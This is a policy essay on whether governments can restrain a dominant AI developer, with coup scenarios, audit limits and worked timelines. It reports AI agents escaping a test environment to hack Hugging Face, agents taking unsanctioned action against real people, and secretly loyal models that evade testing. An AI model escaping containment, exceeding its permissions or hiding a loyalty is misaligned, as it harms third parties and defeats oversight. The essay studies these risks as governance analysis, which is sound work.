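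*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI could instead strengthen the state's ability to act. Better AI surveillance could help a state find a group plotting a coup, though it could also help an authoritarian government find dissenters.

### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar combine several of these channels in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running. Advanced AI could replace many of these people, so that a handful of leaders would no longer need their consent. Davidson and his co-authors identify three conditions that would make such a coup easier:

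- Leaders of a government or company have AI workers that are openly loyal to them personally.
- Somebody has built secret loyalties into systems that others trust.
- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is unusually good at tasks such as weapons design, hacking, strategy or persuasion.

The analysis covers presidents and generals as well as AI executives. A president could openly order military AI to obey him personally. An executive has no legal authority over soldiers, so she would need military AI that was secretly loyal to her, a successful hack or a force of her own. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes how this might begin when an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model and no effective oversight.

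Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, which gives some reason to doubt this risk. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that they are rare, but replies that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power because other forces did not intervene, and that AI workforces could remove the need to recruit people.

A developer's ability to stage a coup also depends heavily on whether the state has already bought automated forces. If people still fly the aircraft and guard the ministries, a secretly loyal model that summarises reports can mislead them but cannot replace them. Larkfield could take over an automated army, whether through secret loyalties or hacking, only once the government had built one. The state can therefore prevent much of this risk itself, provided that fear of a rival country does not push it to automate its forces before checking the systems.

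### Institutions that survive on paper

Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, also worries about power concentrating without a coup. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she describes a country where elections continue but no longer decide much. Party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Most people have no job, so they vote for whoever offers the best state benefits, and they are content because they are getting richer. A small group decides on foreign policy and investment.

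Her main reason is that people would lose leverage. Today an employer needs workers, who can strike, and a government needs taxpayers, who can earn less or rebel. If AI did all the valuable work, most people would have nothing to withhold. A government that got its revenue from AI companies might care as little about its citizens as some oil-rich autocracies do. It would still have legal authority but would lose the will to use it on the public's behalf.

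That condition is far from met. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was equivalent to about $33 billion a year. Even if the US Treasury took all of it, that would be less than 1% of the roughly $5 trillion the federal government collects annually. Hadshar says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stayed at its current level forever. Her prediction depends on AI eventually automating most or all human work. That could happen without a sudden acceleration, though a slower transition would give voters more time to react.

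Hadshar accepts that almost everyone would lose, including many powerful people and the staff of AI companies that are not in the lead, but argues that they might still fail to stop it. Events could move too fast for institutions to respond, people might not understand what was happening, and wars or unemployment could distract them. The winners could also share enough of the new wealth to make other members of the elite comfortable.

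A society that gradually lost power for these reasons would find it hard to say when it happened. Officials could still win a case against Larkfield every few years, so counting lawsuits would be falsely reassuring. A better sign would be whether governments still make decisions that deprive the company of something it strongly wants to keep.

### Can the state still pull the plug?

The host state's best response to all of this is to send police into Larkfield's data centres or cut off their electricity. Either step would do more damage than one might expect given how easily model weights can be moved elsewhere.

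Suppose Larkfield runs a million copies of its model as researchers, lawyers and analysts in three data centres. If officials seized those sites, an executive could still escape with the weights on a portable drive. But if she could then rent only enough chips for a thousand copies, Larkfield would have lost 99.9% of its AI workforce. Cutting the power might not stop data centres that have their own generators, and a foreign government might protect those abroad. Even so, officials who control the main sites can remove most of Larkfield's ability to use its AI against them.

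If AI research accelerates slowly, this reply is close to decisive in an open conflict. Even under rapid acceleration, chips still need electricity, and police could occupy a building in a day. But officials must first know about the danger, be willing to lose the services that depend on the data centres, and have forces that will obey them. Hidden models, dependence and secret loyalties threaten these three conditions respectively. If Larkfield's AI also steers the army's vehicles, the state may still have its territory and weapons but be unable to control them.

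A government can also buy or build AI for its own defence. AISI found that the best open-weight model it had tested by June 2026 was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, a smaller gap than the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. The government can run such a model on its own computers, where Larkfield can't read the government's questions or turn the model off. This makes the model a useful backup if AI progress is slow.

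With rapid acceleration, a model that far behind might be of little use, and Larkfield might stop selling its best model. A public laboratory could try to keep up, but it would need the same scarce chips and researchers. But government systems do not always have to match the attacker's. Paper ballots and switches that only work by hand cannot be hacked, however skilled the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Haigh as saying that the tools to protect Britain from AI-powered cyberattacks already exist and that only the urgency is new. Cotra's first premise therefore holds for some threats, such as finding flaws in software that has to stay online, but not for all.

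Rival developers have a strong motive to resist, since they would be among the first to lose. While they are only months behind, they can sell the government a replacement, and recognise and report suspicious behaviour by the leader. They would be much less useful if the leader pulled far ahead. But 80,000 Hours points out that the acceleration might not last, which would let rivals catch up again.

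Employees can force a company to change course. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. But employees do not always act as a check on their leaders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned as chief executive within days. In both cases, the employees got their way because the company could not function without them, and they would lose that leverage if AI took over most of their work.

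### Why obedience matters

A company's need for many people can protect the public, even if most of them are loyal to the company. Suppose a plan to defy the state needs 100 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and reporting it. The chance that all of them cooperate is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only five people, the chance rises to 0.95^5, or about 77%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real colleagues influence one another.

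Copies of one model do not provide this protection, because they are not independent. If the model always obeys, Larkfield can use a million copies without adding any risk of exposure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could save a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workers with fresh copies, so that none of them developed doubts. But if the model reliably refuses to help deceive a court or disable the police, every copy refuses, and Larkfield's leaders have to find people to do the work.

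This is why Cotra also wants to require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do otherwise. Anthropic already instructs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. However, a company can retrain a model that refuses, whereas a human employee could resign and talk to a journalist.

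The law is also often unclear. Two courts disagreed about Anthropic's designations, and no court ruled on the June export directive, so a model could not have settled either question by reading the statutes. A model that refused whenever the law was disputed would be of little use. Refusal works best as a check in flagrant cases, such as an order to cancel an election or falsify evidence.

An army of AI systems that obeyed a president's every order would replace soldiers who might refuse unlawful ones. A model that refuses only unlawful orders could in principle satisfy the Pentagon's request that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives developers a commercial reason to train more obedient models. Doing so would weaken a check on the state and might also weaken one on the developers.

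Developers cannot be sure their own AI will obey them either. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber test in July 2026 during which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. This suggests that Larkfield's leaders could lose control of the AI they were relying on to defy the state, though it is not evidence that an AI would refuse orders on principle. Neither the company nor the state would be in control if misaligned systems, meaning ones with goals their developers did not intend, cooperated across the US and Chinese militaries against both governments, as Cotra warns they might.

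### What an outsider could verify

Both of Cotra's proposals need a third party to check that companies comply. One clear violation would be enough to show that a model is too obedient or secretly loyal, but it is much harder to show that a model is neither.

If an outsider gives a model n random tests and it passes them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 3,000 successful tests, the limit is 0.1%, so a government that sends the model a million requests a day could still get up to 1,000 failures daily. Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble the real requests. Passing them is almost no evidence against a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances the tester has not thought of.

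Passing the tests is also weak evidence of how other versions of the model behave. Larkfield could submit one that refuses unlawful orders while its leaders use another with the refusals removed. The outsider would have to confirm which weights the company runs internally, as well as examine the product on sale.

Training data offers better evidence, as Lamerton and Roger found, but only if the outsider sees all of it. Larkfield could leave out the incriminating part, so the outsider would also need reliable records showing that this data, and nothing else, produced the weights in use. Larkfield can check such records much more easily than an outsider can, which is a problem if its leaders are the suspects.

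An audit that removed every secret loyalty could also remove a safeguard. Hadshar points out that a well-intentioned company might hide a loyalty in a model so that it could disable the model if a government tried to use it to seize power. The public could not easily tell this safeguard from a plot, and would have to trust the company not to use it for any other purpose.

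## How can a government test and preserve its ability to act?

Officials can check before a crisis whether they meet the five requirements for political reversal, provided they ask about a specific order to a specific company, because the question of whether the state "has power over AI developers" is too vague to answer. For example, they can investigate whether the state could make Larkfield share its best model by next June.

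| Requirement | Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Which law permits this order? | A draft of the order, with a lawyer's written view of how a court would rule |
| Information | Which models does the company use internally, and where are the weights? | Company reports that someone with access to its systems has checked |
| Means of enforcement | Who carries out the order if the company refuses? | Named staff who have practised the job |
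| Will | Which services would fail, and who accepts the consequences? | Results of a trial switch-off, and a minister's signature |
| Time | How long does each step take? | Dates from past cases and rehearsals |

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. No court has tested his allegations, but his experience so far is relevant to most of the questions in the table.

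Bonta relied on two general laws, against public nuisances and unfair business practices. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Even if he won everything he asked for, OpenAI would keep its models and researchers.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has had more trouble getting information. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that he opened a formal investigation in September and sent a subpoena later that month. In his complaint, he says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. His office also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times but hasn't answered detailed questions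 about those incidents. OpenAI says it has published a technical report and an independent one, and will keep sharing information with him. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

California had a financial reason not to act against OpenAI. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) puts the AI industry's venture capital in the state at $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and says this money helped turn a projected budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued anyway, but voters elect him separately from the governor, so he doesn't have to balance the budget, and his lawsuit doesn't threaten the company's existence.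 A governor would find it harder to approve a measure that might drive OpenAI out of the state.

The lawsuit came about four months after the attack, even though OpenAI had itself announced the attack in July. A case about a model unknown outside the company would take longer to reach a court.

### A worked test of reversal time

Suppose Larkfield, an AI developer, has begun using an unreleased model for its own research and is increasing its lead over its rivals. The tax office and the hospitals depend on an older model that it sells. A statute lets a minister order a dominant developer to license its best model to two competitors, who could run it as soon as they received it. Officials want to move public services to those competitors before the minister issues the order, so that Larkfield can't retaliate by withdrawing the older model.

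The times in the table are assumptions, though recent cases suggest their rough length. In the table, the unprepared state takes four months to decide, about as long as California took to sue. A legal challenge takes twelve months. The D.C. Circuit ruled on Anthropic's second designation in under seven, but the request for a rehearing is still open. The hospitals and tax office, which have no plan for a switch, take fifteen months, while the Pentagon needed roughly eight to replace Claude with competitors' models.

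| Step | No preparation | Prepared | Prepared, with services moving during the court case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 months | 1 | 1 |
| Decision | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Legal challenge | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Enforcement | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Replacement of services | 15 | 4 | no extra time |
| **Reversal time** | **42** | **20** | **16** |
| Window of 48 months | passes | passes | passes |
| Window of 18 months | fails by 24 | fails by 2 | passes by 2 |

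The unprepared state can still act if the window is long. If the window is short, no single improvement would be enough for the state to act in time. Even if the services switched instantly, the other steps would take 27 months.

In the second column, Larkfield must report its internal models, and a resident evaluator checks the reports. Officials keep a draft order ready, and the hospitals have rehearsed the switch. These measures save 22 months, but the state still misses the short window.

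To meet it, the state has to start moving services while the court hears the case. Governments can usually change their own suppliers without a judge's approval, and the ruling in Anthropic's favour left the Defense Department free to do so. The four-month replacement can then take place during the twelve-month court case. Without the other preparations, doing both at once would only cut the total from 42 months to 30.

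In the last column, the result depends on how long the court case takes, because the state would act too late if an appeal added three months. The legislature could set a deadline for the judges. If they took two months, about as long as the Supreme Court's steel ruling took, the total would fall to eight months, and replacing the services would become the longest step.

In the long window, officials should worry most about detection, because it is the only step with no natural time limit. If Larkfield hid its model for 15 months instead of 8, the unprepared state would need 49 months to act and would miss the window.

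### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

A real government would not know whether it had 48 months or 18. *The Closing Window*, by Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they came to think it too dangerous, and what could take that ability away. It concerns AI development in general rather than the dominance of one company.

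Barnett starts from a plan for restraint in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would undermine the limit. They would also inspect one another. The plan targets training because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Barnett describes 15 pathways that would make such a plan harder or impossible to carry out, and rates how reversible each one is.

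| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Subversion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | |
| Training limits | | Training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including longer running of models |
| Dangerous models | | | Developing them; releasing them; releasing autonomous ones |
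| Politics | AI company influence; refusal of international inspection; weak enforcement | Societal dependence and public support; geopolitical change | |

Barnett rates company influence as reversible, societal dependence as difficult to reverse, and catastrophically dangerous models as almost impossible to undo, though these are his own judgements and no one has measured them. The last category includes any model that could substantially help to build a directly harmful successor. Ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips, so nobody can prove that a developer has deleted it. Barnett also judges that company influence and societal dependence make each other worse, so a government that tolerates the first for long may end up with the second.

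A safeguard can become less effective as algorithms become more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 10,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would take about 1,100 chips in two years at the slower rate, and about three at the faster rate. Officials who track only large clusters would miss the later model.

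A government that depends on Larkfield, or doesn't know which models the company has, will struggle to end its lead, just as it would struggle to halt AI development. A court that ordered Larkfield to delete a model couldn't confirm that no copy remained. But the host state could act against one company without China's agreement or a worldwide inspection system.

Some of the pathways would help to reverse Larkfield's dominance. Cheaper training and widely available chips make AI harder to restrain, but they also let rivals catch up. If somebody published the weights of Larkfield's best model, Larkfield would lose its capability lead within a day, but the resulting danger might be permanent. Before adopting Barnett's recommendations, a government has to decide whether it is more worried about Larkfield's dominance or about AI becoming harder to restrain.

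### Finding out what a developer has

The least burdensome way to shorten detection time is to require developers to report their internal models. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. About five companies would have emailed the Commerce Department every few months about their safety test results and how they protected their model weights. Developers suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea.

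Such reports are reliable only if the company is honest, so employees need to be able to contradict them. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks. An engineer at Larkfield who came across a hidden model might have no protection if hiding it broke no law. Winter and Bullock support a federal bill that would also cover warnings about substantial and specific dangers to public safety or national security.

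Resident evaluators can check a company's reports from inside. Until this autumn, evaluators mostly worked from outside. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late, because the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in winning this kind of work, but the attack supports its argument.

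In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and nearly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company gave up its right to block METR's reports. Anthropic may still ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

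Anthropic compares METR's researchers to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's permission. METR's researchers may considerably shorten the time it takes to detect problems, but somebody else needs the power to act on what they find.

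OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

One of these assessments comes close to a check for secret loyalties. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will examine whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". But if Larkfield's leaders had planted a loyalty in their model, the model would be doing what its developer intended. A government worried about this would need an evaluator to look for signs that the model works against the customer, both in its training data and in its answers. The government could also give a competitor's model the same sensitive tasks and investigate where their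 answers differ, which might expose a model that distorts routine advice.

### Which audits do laws and promises require?

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The governor signed the law on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits start a year later and apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

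The auditor must be given all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary of the audit's result within 30 days of receiving it.

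However, the auditor checks whether a company follows its own plan for preventing catastrophes such as mass casualties. Larkfield could pass every year while becoming impossible to replace. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its sales rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic takes in $3 million in about 48 minutes.

New York's legislature originally passed a similar requirement in its RAISE Act. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that negotiators removed it after months of heavy influence from industry. The rest of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety plans, and laws the state adopted in October 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility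 Accord* (2026). Lawmakers cited by Dougherty (2026) estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, so developers can hardly ignore them. But Winter and Bullock point out that state governments generally lack the capacity to handle detailed confidential reports.

At the federal level, audits have been promised but not yet carried out. In the White House Accord of 29 September, six technology companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The Accord is voluntary, and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found in October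 that the new federal task force had no stated role in enforcing it.

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation. DLA Piper (2026) describes another proposal, still a discussion draft, under which the federal government would license auditors. President Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, so neither is likely to become law soon.

The task force may be more useful as a test of the government's own readiness. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the task force will review how agencies learn of AI breaches and recommend better responses, including under powers they already have. Its report is due around the start of February. Clayton, who leads the task force, says "the risk of not being first is high," which suggests he would be reluctant to slow a leading US developer.

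### Staff, suppliers and rehearsals

A regulator who receives an audit needs staff who can understand it. Winter and Bullock want governments to hire more experts than today's rules require, so that the experts are available in an emergency. Britain has given its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its US counterpart. Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve of private-sector experts whom the US government could call in. The reserve would help during a takeover or an inspection, unless most of its members worked for Larkfield.

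Keeping a second supplier ready costs money every month, and the benefit may never come. Suppose the state pays a competitor €30 million a month for three years, about €1.1 billion in total, to stay ready to take over the tax office and the hospitals. In the worked test, preparation cut the time needed to replace Larkfield from 15 months to 4, and each month without Larkfield costs this state €500 million. If Larkfield withdrew its service, having the second supplier ready would save €5.5 billion. On these figures, the expected saving exceeds the contract's cost if the chance of a withdrawal over the three years is above about 20%. The contract also makes a withdrawal less likely, because Larkfield would gain less by threatening one.

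A contract with a second supplier doesn't show that switching to it will work, as NASA learned from Boeing's capsule. The tax office could run one district on the competitor's model for a week each year and record what breaks. Hospitals would have to start with tasks where failure wouldn't endanger patients, such as scheduling. A rehearsal would also provide a measured figure to replace the four months assumed in the test.

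Compute tracking would help officials find large training runs and know which buildings to enter. Barnett proposes tamper-resistant chips that have to confirm their location to work. Officials could then see where Larkfield's chips are, but they would need further monitoring to learn what the chips are doing.

### What standing powers cost

Inspectors, draft orders and a spare supplier help a government act faster against a company, whether the company is dangerous or merely critical of the government. A federal court has already found that the US government retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. A government that can take over a developer quickly can also keep the developer's dominance for itself.

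Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because such powers could be abused. They prefer reporting, testing, hiring and security, which they consider hard to abuse, and want elected politicians to supervise these measures. They also suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, though outsiders would struggle to verify that a system does.

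Officials could abuse even a power to gather information, by overwhelming an unfriendly developer with demands for documents or passing its plans to a favoured competitor. One protection would be to send the same demands to every developer above a published size, so that officials cannot choose whom to target. OpenAI already complains that California has singled it out for a problem every major laboratory shares.

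### Acting before the danger is clear

Barnett recommends acting early because no visible signal marks the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or how to tell whether a particular model could set off dangerous development by itself.

Suppose the window is equally likely to close in any month of the next five years. A prepared government that needs 16 months succeeds if the window lasts longer than that, so its chance of success is (60 − 16)/60, or about 73%. If it first waits a year for better evidence, it needs 28 months and its chance falls to about 53%. An unprepared government, which needs 42 months, has a 30% chance even if it starts today. Waiting is worthwhile only if the year's evidence prevents mistakes that matter more than the 20 percentage points lost.

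Such mistakes are common when governments regulate technology early. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months, DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to build capacity now and leave most binding rules for later, or to write rules that take effect only when a model reaches a stated capability.

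Early rules can also entrench the leader. If compliance costs every developer €20 million a year, Larkfield pays 0.05% of its €40 billion turnover, while a newcomer with €500 million pays 4%. Illinois limits this problem with its revenue threshold. The White House Accord may worsen it, because the signatories will meet regularly to set standards. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the signatories' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

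Barnett's chip proposals carry a larger risk of this kind. He would limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them towards renting from large cloud companies, whose data centres are easier to monitor. Universities and new developers would then depend even more on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A government that fears catastrophic AI might accept that dependence, but one that mainly fears Larkfield would weaken the competitors it needs. It could start instead by lining up second suppliers and running rehearsals, which cost taxpayers money but don't raise any rival's costs.
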